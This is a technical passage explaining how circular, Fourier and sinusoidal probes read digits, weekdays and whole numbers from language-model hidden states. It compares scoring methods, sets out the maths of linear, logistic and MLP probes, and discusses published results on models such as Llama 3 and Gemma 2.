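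Engels and colleagues limited the number of weights by fitting their probe to five principal components. If the rows of the matrix V are the first five principal directions, the probe computes

(c, s) = P V x,

where P has two rows and five columns. For weekdays, these ten weights have to match 98 target coordinates. In a related experiment, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe inside the two-dimensional plane that their sparse autoencoder had found, which leaves only four weights.

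Five components can fit a cycle of seven values fairly well even when the values are in the wrong order. The 49 prompts contain each weekday seven times, and the averages for the seven days differ in at most six independent directions. Suppose the five components capture only differences between days. If we shuffled the days around the circle, the best linear fit would still explain five sixths of the variation in the averages' target coordinates, on average over all orders. For the 12 months, the figure would be five elevenths. A good fit in five components is therefore only weak evidence that the weekdays are in the right order. The PCA plots that show the ring without using any labels are better evidence.

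Holding out individual prompts doesn't solve this problem, because every weekday still occurs in the training set. A stricter test is to leave out one day, such as Thursday, fit the probe to the other six, and check whether Thursday lands between Wednesday and Friday. The probe must use fewer than five components for this test, because five components and a bias can fit six days in any order. Levy and Geva's test is closer to this standard, because each held-out number is new to the probe, although its digits have all occurred in other numbers.

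Reducing the dimensions can also remove the plane that the probe needs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* searched the first five components for a ring of answers at the last token of its prompts and could not find one reliably before layers 22 to 25. This search could have missed a ring that accounted for little of the variance in earlier layers. For its Fourier probes, the paper used whole hidden states from an addition task with 10,000 possible prompts, which is more than the number of entries in each hidden state, but those prompts have only 199 different sums.

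Ridge regression keeps every principal direction, whereas PCA keeps only the first few. It multiplies the least-squares weight in each direction by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ² is the sum of the squared coordinates of the centred training examples in that direction. Directions with a large spread are almost unaffected, and those with a small spread lose most of their weight. The right λ depends on the scale of the hidden states (doubling every entry quadruples the λ needed for the same effect), so it should be chosen separately for each layer on held-out data.

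Ridge regression also pulls the predicted points towards the centre. If c and s shrink by the same factor, the angles don't change. If the two coordinates rely on directions with different spreads, they shrink by different factors, so the ring becomes an ellipse and some angles shift. For example, shrinking c to 90% and s to 60% moves a point from 45 degrees to 33.7 degrees, almost a third of the 36 degrees each digit covers.

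### Rounding and scoring

The final reading is round(pθ/2π) mod p. We round to the nearest step because rounding down would turn a 3 at 107 degrees into a 2.

Exact accuracy, the share of readings that match the correct value, is the easiest score to understand, but it depends on the number of values. Guessing gives 50% for odd and even numbers, 12.5% for eight equally common digits and 10% for ten. *Convergent Evolution* corrects for this in its tests of ordinary classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which for equally common values is

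κ = (accuracy − 1/p) / (1 − 1/p).

Guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 84% corresponds to 0.82 for choosing among ten digits but 0.68 for telling odd numbers from even. *Convergent Evolution* averages its scores over 30 runs, using ten different splits of the data for each of three random seeds.

Small test sets make small differences in accuracy hard to interpret. On 240 examples, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Choosing the best layer on the same test set also biases the result upwards, since the highest of 26 or 32 noisy scores is usually too high. Levy and Geva's main results average over all layers from the third onwards, which avoids that choice.

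Accuracy counts a reading one step off and a reading on the opposite side of the circle as equally wrong. The mean circular error distinguishes them by averaging the shorter distance around the circle between each reading and the true value. Random readings give an average of p/4, which is 2.5 steps for digits. An ordinary mean error, like the smooth L1 loss, would wrongly count 9.9 as nearly ten steps from 0.

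Probes with different faults can have the same mean circular error. A probe that is right 90% of the time and five steps off otherwise has a mean error of 0.5, as does one that is right half the time and one step off otherwise. A constant rotation can also look like general failure. If every reading is one step too high, the accuracy is zero and the mean error is 1, but rotating the angles back by one step would correct every reading. Counting how often each value is read as each other value distinguishes the first two probes and reveals a constant rotation.

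The third common score is R-squared, the share of the variation in the target coordinates that the predictions explain. It is the natural score for Fourier probes because they are regressions, but it also counts errors in the radius. If all values are equally common and every prediction has the correct angle but a radius of 0.3 instead of 1, accuracy is 100% but R-squared is 0.51.

Accuracy can also be poor despite a high R-squared when the period is long. Suppose R-squared is 0.98 and the errors are normally distributed and equally large in all directions. The typical error in the angle is about 5.7 degrees. For a decimal digit, the angle can be off by up to 18 degrees before it gives the wrong digit, so almost every reading is correct. For a cycle of 100 values, the limit is 1.8 degrees, and only about a quarter of the readings are correct.

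No single score covers the angle, the radius and the size of the mistakes, so it is best to report several on the same test examples. The pseudocode below uses ridge regression, which avoids the wrap-around problem and the unstable gradients near the centre. It centres the hidden states and uses the average target q as the bias.

```
given: hidden states X (one per row), values t from 0 to p-1, period p

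split the examples into training, validation and test sets,
    keeping near-duplicates (such as steps of one solution) together
Y = [cos(2πt/p), sin(2πt/p)]

for each layer, number of components k and penalty λ:
    m = mean of X_train
    q = mean of Y_train
    V = first k principal directions of X_train - m, one per row
        (or the identity matrix, to keep all directions)
    Z = (X_train - m) Vᵀ
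    W = inverse(ZᵀZ + λI) Zᵀ (Y_train - q)
    compute the mean circular error on the validation set

keep the settings with the smallest validation error
(c, s)  = (X_test - m) Vᵀ W + q
radius  = sqrt(c² + s²)
steps   = p · (atan2(s, c) mod 2π) / 2π
reading = round(steps) mod p
error   = min(|steps - t|, p - |steps - t|)

report accuracy, mean error, R-squared and the spread of the radii
repeat everything with shuffled labels and with an untrained network
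```

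## Reading whole numbers from several angles

The angle for a decimal digit can be off by up to 18 degrees before the reading changes. On a circle with p values, the limit is 180/p degrees, or 0.09 degrees for 2,000 values. For a point at radius 1, the smallest shift that changes a decimal digit is 0.31, whereas on a circle of 2,000 values a shift of 0.0016 can turn 1,200 into 1,201.

Using several circles avoids this problem. Four circles with ten values each can distinguish 10,000 numbers, and each circle still tolerates an error of up to 18 degrees.

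### One probe for each digit

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the whole numbers up to 2,000, each as a prompt on its own. They fitted a separate circular probe for every layer, base and digit position. Reading 1,482 therefore takes four probes in base 10 and five in base 5, where it is written 21412. A reading counts as correct only if every digit is right.

The table shows some of the bases they tried. The means cover layer 3 onward, and the tolerance is the largest angular error that leaves a digit unchanged.

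| Base | Digits in 1,999 | Tolerance | Llama 3 8B, mean | Mistral 7B, mean | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 90° | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 36° | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 4 | 25.7° | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 4 | 20° | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4 | 18° | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 4 | 16.4° | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
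| 1,000 | 2 | 0.18° | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.09° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In base 10, the probes read the whole number correctly in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. If errors in different digits are independent, each digit is right about 98% of the time. Bases 9 and 11 are the fairest comparison because they need the same number of digits as base 10 and have almost the same tolerance. Their mean accuracy is at most 12%, so the advantage of base 10 must come from the way the models represent numbers.

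Some digits may be readable in the other bases despite the low scores. In base 9, a probe that guessed the last digit would be right 11% of the time. If it also got all three of the others right in about two thirds of cases, it would score 0.07 or 0.08, as the real probes did. The higher digits depend mostly on a number's size, which a model can represent without using base 9. In base 2, a number has up to eleven digits, and a score of 0.16 corresponds to about 85% accuracy on each.

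Base 5 is the exception, and Levy and Geva note its high score but don't explain it. A likely reason is that 5 divides 10, 25 divides 100, and so on, so a number's last k digits in base 5 depend only on its last k decimal digits. For example, every decimal number that ends in 7 ends in 2 in base 5. In base 9 or 11, the last digit depends on all the decimal digits.

### Why base 2,000 fails

Exact accuracy is a poor test of whether a circle of 2,000 values exists. Suppose the circle exists and the probe's angle has a typical error of 3.6 degrees. A probe for decimal digits with normally distributed errors of this size would read nearly every digit correctly. But on the circle of 2,000 values, 3.6 degrees is 20 steps, so only about 2% of the readings would be exact. The best layer in Llama 3 8B also scores about 2%, or about four of the 200 held-out numbers.

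Mistral 7B's result is a stronger hint that precision is the problem. Its best layer scored 14% in base 1,000, where guessing the last three digits would be right 0.1% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, this implies a typical error of about one degree, or three steps. Such a circle would be accurate by most standards, yet 86% of its readings count as failures. The mean circular error would show whether the misses were small, but Levy and Geva report only exact accuracy. Choosing the best layer also inflates these scores somewhat.

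Part of the error may come from the probes. Levy and Geva fitted thousands of weights to 1,800 numbers, which may not locate a plane precisely enough to distinguish angles 0.18 degrees apart. Their results support their conclusion that a single circle is not accurate enough for arithmetic, but do not show that the models lack a representation of the whole value. Levy and Geva acknowledge that several representations may coexist.

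### Number words and scattered errors

The digit planes also work for numbers written as words. Levy and Geva applied the Llama 3 8B probes, which were trained only on numerals, to the words from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked in layer 14 at 68.6%, or 35 of the 51 words. The model must therefore represent words and numerals in partly the same planes. However, the test covers few numbers, and the figure is again for the best layer.

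Levy and Geva first suspected a digit-based representation because of the mistakes models make. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. Models are more likely to get the hundreds or tens digit wrong, answering 633 or 823, than to answer 831 or 834, which are closer in value. In 5,000 additions of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, showed a similar pattern on longer sums.

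They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers is larger, using pairs from 0 to 999 that differ in only one digit. The model was wrong on 6% of pairs that differ in the units digit, 3% in the tens digit and 8% in the hundreds digit. If it compared positions on a number line, it should find 121 and 122 much harder to tell apart than 121 and 821.

The comparison task is good evidence against a simple number line, but errors in sums can also arise when a model writes its answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models add. One of them, GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, answered 80% of the addition problems correctly. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too small and 27.9% were exactly 10 too large, according to Kantamneni's post on the work.

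Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's scores for the possible answers rise and fall, most often with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above and below the correct answer also score highly. Errors in multiples of 10 therefore fit any representation with a period of 10, whether or not it stores the tens digit separately. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which explains why answers that are too small are more common. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested and rejected an obvious alternative explanation, that the model fails to carry the ten.

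### Digit targets and Fourier targets

A digit probe and a Fourier probe can both read the tens place, but they have different targets. A digit probe treats the tens digit as one of ten separate values. The tens digit of 37 is 3, so the target is at 108 degrees, the same as for every other number from 30 to 39. The target of a Fourier probe with period 100 moves 3.6 degrees each time the number increases by 1, so for 37 it is at 133.2 degrees.

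| Number | Target for the tens digit | Target at period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 72° | 104.4° |
| 30 | 108° | 108° |
| 37 | 108° | 133.2° |
| 39 | 108° | 140.4° |
| 40 | 144° | 144° |

The two kinds of probe are identical for the units digit, because counting up by one always moves that digit one full step. Both place 37 at 252 degrees.

It is hard to tell from accuracy on the tens digit which arrangement a model uses. If a model has only a smooth circle with period 100, a digit probe can rotate it by 16.2 degrees so that the numbers from 30 to 39 lie between 91.8 and 124.2 degrees, and all of these angles round to 3. The numbers 30 and 39 are only 1.8 degrees from the borders, so noise would mostly cause errors on numbers that end in 0 or 9. R-squared doesn't help much either, because a perfect circle with period 100 explains 96.8% of the variation in the tens-digit targets.

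Averaging all numbers with the same tens digit, as Levy and Geva did for their plot of a tens-digit ring, also hides the difference between separate digits and a smooth circle, because the averages form ten evenly spaced points in either case. Plotting individual numbers would be a better test. With separate digits, the points for 30 to 39 should gather around one angle, whereas on a smooth circle they should lie in order along an arc.

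### Fourier probes and the helix

Training fits the two regressions of a Fourier probe with period T so that, approximately,

u · x + b₁ = cos(2πn/T) and v · x + b₂ = sin(2πn/T),

where n is the number. Multiplying the resulting angle by T/360 gives the remainder of n after division by T. Unlike a digit probe's reading, this remainder does not have to be a whole number, and its fractional part helps when combining several circles.

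Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the hidden state as a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line. The formula in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* is

x = C B(n), with B(n) = [n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), …, cos(2πn/Tₖ), sin(2πn/Tₖ)].

This predicts the hidden state from the number, the reverse of what a probe does. Each column of the matrix C is the hidden-state direction for one entry of B(n). Kantamneni and Tegmark recover the entries from a hidden state by multiplying it by the pseudoinverse of C, a matrix that undoes C as closely as possible.

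They use the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which give B(n) nine entries. At period 2 the sine is zero for every whole number, so the circle reduces to two opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd. They chose 2, 5 and 10 because a Fourier analysis of GPT-J's hidden states had clear peaks there. The case for 100 is weaker because many long periods had large components, and choosing 100 also relies on the assumption that text favours base 10. The straight line comes from the first principal component, which rises almost linearly from 0 to 99 and then jumps at the three-digit numbers.

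To fit C, they reduced the hidden states to 100 dimensions with PCA and then used linear regression. They tested the shape by fitting the helix to all numbers except those ending in 3, then projecting the missing numbers onto it. These fell roughly in the right places. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. This is stronger evidence of a continuous curve than a good fit to numbers already in the training set. The results for sums varied more across models. A helix for a + b fits the hidden state at the last token well in GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, but considerably worse in Llama 3.1 8B.

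An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), found that long periods mainly give the approximate size of the answer, while short ones determine properties such as whether it is even or odd. *A Geometric Calculator*, a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes numbers in much the same way. In its example, 17 is at position 1 on the circle for period 2, position 2 for period 5, position 7 for period 10 and position 17 for period 100.

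These four circles can't distinguish 17 from 117, because both numbers have the same remainder when divided by each period. A set of circles repeats after the least common multiple of its periods, which is 100 here. Reading larger numbers requires a circle with a longer period, such as 1,000, or the straight-line component of the helix.

### Combining two readings

Suppose two Fourier probes read the number 37. The probe with period 100 gives an angle of 129.6 degrees, which is a reading of 36.0. The probe with period 10 gives 249.8 degrees, which is a reading of 6.94. Their errors in angle are similar, at 3.6 and 2.2 degrees, but they equal a whole step at period 100 and only 0.06 of a step at period 10.

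1. The reading of 6.94 rounds to 7, so the number must be 7, 17, 27, 37 or another number ending in 7.
2. The closest of these to 36.0 is 37.

If r₁₀ and r₁₀₀ are the two readings, the same calculation in one formula is

n = round(r₁₀ + 10 · round((r₁₀₀ − r₁₀)/10)).

In the example, (36.0 − 6.94)/10 is 2.9, which rounds to 3, and 6.94 + 30 rounds to 37.

The longer circle is needed only to distinguish numbers that are ten apart, so its reading can be off by up to about five steps, or 18 degrees. If it were used alone, its reading could be off by only 1.8 degrees. A circle with period 1,000 could extend the method to three digits, again with a tolerance of about 18 degrees.

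Extracting the tens digit too early can give the wrong number. If the readings for 41 are 39.6 and 1.1, taking the 3 from 39.6 and the 1 from 1.1 gives 31. The formula gives 41, because 39.6 is much closer to 41 than to 31.

Another way to combine the circles is to score each candidate and choose the one with the highest score. The score is the sum, over all the circles, of the cosine of the angle between the candidate's ideal point and the probe's point, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. In the example with readings of 36.0 and 6.94, the score is 1.997 for 37, 1.84 for 27 and 1.83 for 36. This method extends easily to many circles.

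### Sinusoidal probes

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that scores all the numbers from 0 to 999 in a similar way. They applied it to token embeddings, and each model has only one embedding for each number. An ordinary classifier would have no training example at all for a held-out number such as 42, so it could not learn to recognize it. The sinusoidal probe gets around this by describing every number with the same set of waves:

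score(n) = (W_out Sₙ) · (W_in x).

The probe works as follows.

1. The matrix W_in reduces the embedding x to 100 values.
2. A fixed table S lists the sines and cosines of each number at many frequencies. Its column for n is Sₙ.
3. The matrix W_out converts this column into another 100 values.
4. The score is the dot product of the two sets of values, and the number with the highest score is the reading.

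Training adjusts only W_in and W_out. Because W_out applies to the columns of all numbers, the probe can also score numbers missing from its training data. Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and held out one group at a time. The probe chose only among the training numbers during training, but among all 1,000 numbers in the test.

They tested models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and described the probe's accuracy as near-perfect for most of them. In the 1B version of Llama 3, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Accuracy fell to zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, so the probe's flexibility alone does not explain its success. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. That model still got 99.95% of additions right, so accurate arithmetic does not require embeddings that this probe can read.

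The misread numbers seem to cause more errors in arithmetic. The addition test used inputs from 1 to 499, so the number 4 was the only one of the four misread numbers that could occur as an input. It appears in 0.4% of the possible pairs, but 4.6% of Llama 3 1B's errors involved a misread input. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of all four numbers to fit the probe's pattern, the error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

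Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, developed a stricter version for hidden states throughout the network. It drops the flexible matrix W_out and gives each of the 100 values zₖ in W_in x a single wave with a learned amplitude aₖ, phase φₖ and frequency fₖ:

score(n) = Σₖ zₖ aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖn).

We can see how this relates to circular probes by taking two waves with the same frequency f and an amplitude of 1, a quarter turn apart. If their two values are c and s, they contribute

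c cos(fn) + s sin(fn) = r cos(θ − fn),

where r and θ are the radius and angle of the point (c, s). This is the cosine score from the previous example multiplied by the radius, so a point near the centre has less influence. The training does not force the waves into such pairs, but a probe that learns them is in effect adding up the votes of several circular probes.

Štefánik and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of six models, using numbers from ordinary text about topics such as medicine and cooking, and tested them on numbers absent from the training data. Both the old and the new version were more than 80% accurate in all but two cases and more than 90% accurate in most. The weakest results were mainly in the first and last layers. Levy and Geva almost never recovered the exact number in Llama 3 8B with a single circle of 1,000 values. Probes that use many frequencies succeeded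 in models of the same family, which supports the view that the single circle lacked precision.

In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on mathematical prompts, but those trained on mathematical prompts did poorly on ordinary text. Probes fitted to bare numbers, like those of Levy and Geva, may also do poorly on ordinary text. Probes transferred better between layers. A probe trained on all layers but one read the remaining layer with close to 100% accuracy, except at the start and end of the network.

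### Long numbers and other ordered values

Štefánik and colleagues also tested how well a probe could read the earlier tokens of a long number from the hidden state of its last token. They used a 1B Llama model and numbers of two to six tokens in news articles. The probe read the token just before the last one with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

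TunedLens is a general-purpose method that translates a hidden state into the words the model would go on to predict. It recovered earlier number pieces at most two tokens back, with only about 50% accuracy. The information was present, but TunedLens, which was not designed for the wave pattern, missed much of it.

Štefánik and colleagues also tested the new probe on weekdays, months and number words, leaving one value out of the training data at a time and testing the probe on that value. In all six models, it read 6 of the 7 weekdays and 11 of the 12 months correctly. The older version read 3 to 7 weekdays and 5 to 10 months correctly. For the words from "one" to "ten", the new probe got 8 right in some models but only 5 in another.

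Every error on weekdays and months was on the first item in the list, Monday or January. When Štefánik and colleagues reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. This points to a fault in how the probe handles the value 0 rather than anything unusual about Monday. The reported scores are the best ones on the held-out values, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

The same probes can read results that a model has not yet written. For prompts asking for the product of two numbers, the new probe read the correct result with more than 80% accuracy. Readings were less accurate when the model went on to give a wrong answer. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that a clean wave pattern helps the model answer correctly.

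### When a Fourier peak gives a readable remainder

A Fourier analysis can find periods in number embeddings without training a probe. It arranges the embeddings e(n) in numerical order and computes, for each period T,

F(T) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πin/T),

where N is the number of embeddings. A value of F(T) that is much larger than those at neighbouring periods is a Fourier peak. *Convergent Evolution* found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and also in older word embeddings such as GloVe. It even found them in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

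However, a peak does not guarantee that a probe can read the remainder. The paper proves that a linear classifier can't identify remainders after division by T if the embeddings have no Fourier component at period T or its harmonics. It also proves that these components can be arbitrarily large while the best linear classifier does hardly better than guessing.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let

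e(n) = (n mod 10) + 20⌊n/10⌋,

where ⌊n/10⌋ is n/10 rounded down. The numbers 0 to 9 lie at positions 0 to 9, the numbers 10 to 19 at positions 20 to 29, and so on. The regular gaps produce a strong peak at period 10. But the numbers ending in 7 lie at 7, 27, 47 and so on, with every other ending in between. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide the line into at most ten stretches, so it gets no more than 10.9% of the numbers from 0 to 999 right. A circular probe has no better chance, because its linear map turns the line into another straight line and not a circle.

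Remainders are readable if their average embeddings are far apart compared with the spread among numbers that share a remainder. Only spread in the directions that separate the averages matters. *Convergent Evolution* trained a transformer and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger Fourier component at period 10, but the spread among numbers with the same remainder hid the differences between remainders. Cohen's kappa for the units digit was 85% for the transformer and close to zero for the LSTM. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, raised the LSTM's score to 39%.

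The training text also matters. When the researchers replaced each number in the text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's peaks remained but its score fell to chance. The peaks can therefore come from frequencies alone, presumably because round numbers are especially common. In another version, the researchers kept realistic sequences of numbers but put them in unrelated text, and the score was 29%. The words around a number evidently help a model learn its last digit.

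Models trained only on addition need a different explanation, because they see no ordinary text. In the nine-digit task, a number can span several three-digit tokens. To add 375,482 and 140,731, the model has to produce 213 as the last token, which is the remainder when 482 + 731 is divided by 1,000. The carried 1 goes into the token before it, which is 375 + 140 + 1 = 516. The model therefore has to learn addition that wraps around at 1,000. In the three-digit task, no sum exceeds 999, so every number and sum fits in one token and nothing wraps around.

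This probably explains why circular probes could read the units digit after nine-digit training (84% accuracy) but not after three-digit training (11%). These tasks differ in more than the length of the numbers, so the researchers also trained models on six-digit addition with two ways of splitting numbers into tokens. The remainders became readable with three digits per token, but not when most numbers had their own token.

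The periods also depend on the base. Probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from a model trained on addition in base 15. In base 16, the peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. According to *Convergent Evolution*, this is because 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, so a model can split the task into two smaller cycles, whereas 16 is a power of 2.

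In eight existing models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, kappa for the units digit was at least 99%. The remainder after division by 7 was unreadable or nearly unreadable in all but the largest, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84%. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8% for the remainder after division by 3 but only 10.5% for division by 9. This may explain why Levy and Geva's probes had a mean accuracy of only 0.06 in base 3. The last digit in base 3 is the remainder after division by 3, but the last two digits together require the remainder after division by 9.

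Similar results hold for numbers up to 999,999, which take up two or three tokens. In the middle layers of seven models, classifiers read the remainder after division by 1,000 from the last token's hidden state with a kappa between 88% and 99%. These classifiers have a separate weight vector for each remainder, so they can succeed even if the remainders do not lie on a circle. The 84% after nine-digit addition is more direct evidence of a circle because that probe used only two dimensions.

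## Comparison with linear, logistic and neural network probes

A linear probe predicts a value by taking a single weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and rounding it to a whole number. It is simpler than a circular probe, but it nearly always gives the wrong value when the hidden states lie on a perfect circle.

### A linear probe on a perfect circle

Suppose the values 0 to m − 1 lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with the value t at the angle θ = 2πt/m. Within this plane, a linear probe's reading has the form a + b cos θ + d sin θ. For three or more values, the cosines and sines average zero, have a variance of ½ each and are uncorrelated. Least squares therefore sets b to twice the average of t cos θ and d to twice the average of t sin θ, which gives

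reading = (m − 1)/2 − cos θ − cot(π/m) sin θ.

The variance of these readings is ½(1 + cot²(π/m)), which equals 1/(2 sin²(π/m)). The values themselves have a variance of (m² − 1)/12. R-squared is the first variance divided by the second:

R² = 6/((m² − 1) sin²(π/m)).

This comes to 0.66 for weekdays and 0.63 for both decimal digits and months. As m grows, it tends to 6/π², or 0.61.

For digits, the best fit is 4.5 − cos θ − 3.08 sin θ. The table's second column shows its readings, and the third shows those of the best linear fit when the hidden state also contains perfect circles with periods 5 and 2.

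| Digit | Reading, period 10 only | Reading, periods 10, 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 7.12 | 5.00 |
| 7 | 7.74 | 8.24 |
| 8 | 7.12 | 8.24 |
| 9 | 5.50 | 7.00 |

With one circle, eight of the ten digits are wrong after rounding. The readings for 4 and 5 both fall halfway between whole numbers, so with a little noise each is right about half the time. Overall accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing, even though R-squared is 0.63.

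Real hidden states have other directions that a linear probe can use. The average hidden states for the ten digits can differ in up to nine directions, and if they differ in all nine, some weighted sum gives every digit exactly. But the probe needs most of these directions to do well. Periods 10, 5 and 2 stand out in Fourier analyses of number embeddings, and together they raise R-squared only to 0.84. Even without noise, the probe then reads only the digits 1, 4, 5 and 8 correctly.

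A direction that encodes a number's size can also help the probe read some digits. Among numbers below 1,000, the hundreds digit never falls as the number grows, so the probe can read it from a precise size direction alone. The same direction doesn't help with the units digit, which returns to 0 every ten numbers.

### The circular probe as a restricted logistic probe

A logistic probe has a separate weight vector wₖ for each value k and picks the value with the largest score wₖ · x. We can build such a probe from the two weight vectors of a circular probe:

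wₖ = cos(2πk/m) u + sin(2πk/m) v.

If the hidden state's point has radius r and angle θ, the score for k is

wₖ · x = r cos(θ − 2πk/m).

This is the nearest-mark rule again, so the two probes always give the same reading. A circular probe is therefore a logistic probe whose weight vectors all lie in one plane. These vectors point in evenly spaced directions if u and v are perpendicular and equally long. Otherwise their tips lie on an ellipse in hidden-state space, although the marks remain evenly spaced in the probe's coordinates.

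The weight vectors of an ordinary logistic probe are unconstrained. Only the differences between scores affect its reading, so it separates ten digits within a subspace of up to nine dimensions, as *Convergent Evolution* notes for the general case. Under the same loss, the best logistic fit to the training examples is always at least as good as the best circular fit. The comparison is therefore about what the circular probe loses and gains by being restricted to one plane.

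Circular probes do worst relative to logistic probes when the digits differ mainly outside a period-10 plane. For example, a hidden state might have one direction for odd and even and a circle with period 5. A logistic probe can read every digit from this state, because the remainders after dividing by 2 and 5 together determine the digit. A circular probe can't read all ten, because waves with periods 2 and 5 can't add up to one that makes a single turn over ten digits.

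A logistic probe can also tolerate more noise than a circular one. Suppose each of the ten digits has its own direction, at right angles to the others, as unrelated labels might. A linear map can still place these ten points around a circle in the right order, so a circular probe would read them perfectly without noise. However, the map also amplifies noise in the hidden state. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the circular probe tolerates only about a fifth as much as the logistic probe.

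High accuracy from a circular probe therefore does not prove that the hidden states form a ring. This accuracy is stronger evidence of a ring if a logistic probe does no better, since separate labels should give the logistic probe an advantage in noisy data.

The circular probe needs only two weight vectors, while a logistic probe for ten values needs ten. Every training example helps fit the whole circle, so unlike a logistic probe, it can read a value that was missing from its training data. The circular probe also measures how far a reading is from the next value, and it gives a plane in which to intervene on the hidden state.

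A logistic probe can also fail to read the remainder after division by 5 from a circle with period 10. The digits 2 and 7, for example, both leave a remainder of 2 but are opposite each other on the circle. A five-class logistic probe needs one weight vector that gives both a high score, and no direction in the plane does that. This may explain an odd result in *Convergent Evolution*. For a transformer trained on ordinary text, Cohen's kappa was 85% for the remainder after division by 10 but only 64% for division by 5. Merging the ten-class readings in pairs would have given at least 84% for division by 5.

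A neural network probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), can merge such opposite points. An MLP computes many weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero and combines the results in a second set of weighted sums. This lets it bend and fold the hidden-state space and read arrangements that a logistic probe cannot, but it also has many more weights that it can use to memorize its training data.

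### Four probes on the same sums

Sun and colleagues compared all four types of probe on their addition problems in Gemma 2 2B, with two worked examples before each question. At the equals sign, each probe predicted the hundreds digit the model was about to write. The researchers balanced the 800 prompts across the eight possible digits and between right and wrong answers.

The table lists the number of trainable parameters in each probe for Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 entries. The MLP has 512 hidden units. Accuracy is how often a probe predicts the digit the model outputs, whether or not that digit is correct. The table gives the accuracy reached in the last layers for the first two tests, and the accuracy at each probe's best layer for free-form text.

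| Probe | Weights and biases | Plain additions | Structured steps | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,305 | low | low | 3% |
| Circular | 4,608 | about 92% | about 85% | 66% |
| Logistic | 23,040 | about 92% | about 92% | 87% |
| MLP | 1,185,290 | about 92% | about 92% | 85% |

On plain additions, the circular probe is as accurate as an MLP with 257 times as many weights. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents digits on a circle, and the noise argument above lends some support to that interpretation. But the test set has only 240 prompts, so it could miss differences of a few percentage points. A stronger test would shuffle the order of the digits around the circle and retrain the circular probe. If the digits form a ring, the probe's accuracy should drop sharply. Shuffling wouldn't affect a logistic probe, because it would only rename the classes.

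The shared ceiling of 92% probably reflects the limited training data more than the hidden states. After the last layer, a transformer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, apart from some rescaling that doesn't change which digit scores highest. The model's output step is therefore a logistic classifier for this digit. If the model always writes the highest-scoring token, a logistic probe with the same weights would always be right on the last hidden state. The probes fitted on 560 training examples reach at most 92%.

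The balanced data may also make the task harder than usual. Gemma 2 2B gets nearly 99% of these sums right, but half the prompts in the set are ones it got wrong. In two other small models, Kadlčík and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to have a lower probability than right ones. If Gemma behaves similarly, many of its wrong digits are only a little more probable than another digit, and a slightly inaccurate probe could easily pick that one instead.

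The linear probe's low accuracy doesn't rule out a direction that roughly follows the size of the answer, because any error of more than half a digit rounds to the wrong answer. These digits occupy only the arc from 2 to 9. On a perfect ten-digit circle, the best linear fit to that arc would have an R-squared of 0.89 but would read only 3, 5, 6 and 8 correctly. If the probe's errors are normally distributed, an R-squared of 0.90 gives 51% accuracy on these eight digits, and 92% accuracy requires an R-squared of 0.984.

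Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters that splits numbers into tokens differently from Gemma. The circular, logistic and MLP probes again exceeded 90% accuracy in the final layers on plain additions. Results on structured steps were similar to Gemma's. In Gemma, the probes did about as well on a mixture of 800 additions and 800 subtractions, and they remained accurate when the numbers being added ranged from 100 to 99,999.

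### Where the circular probe does worse

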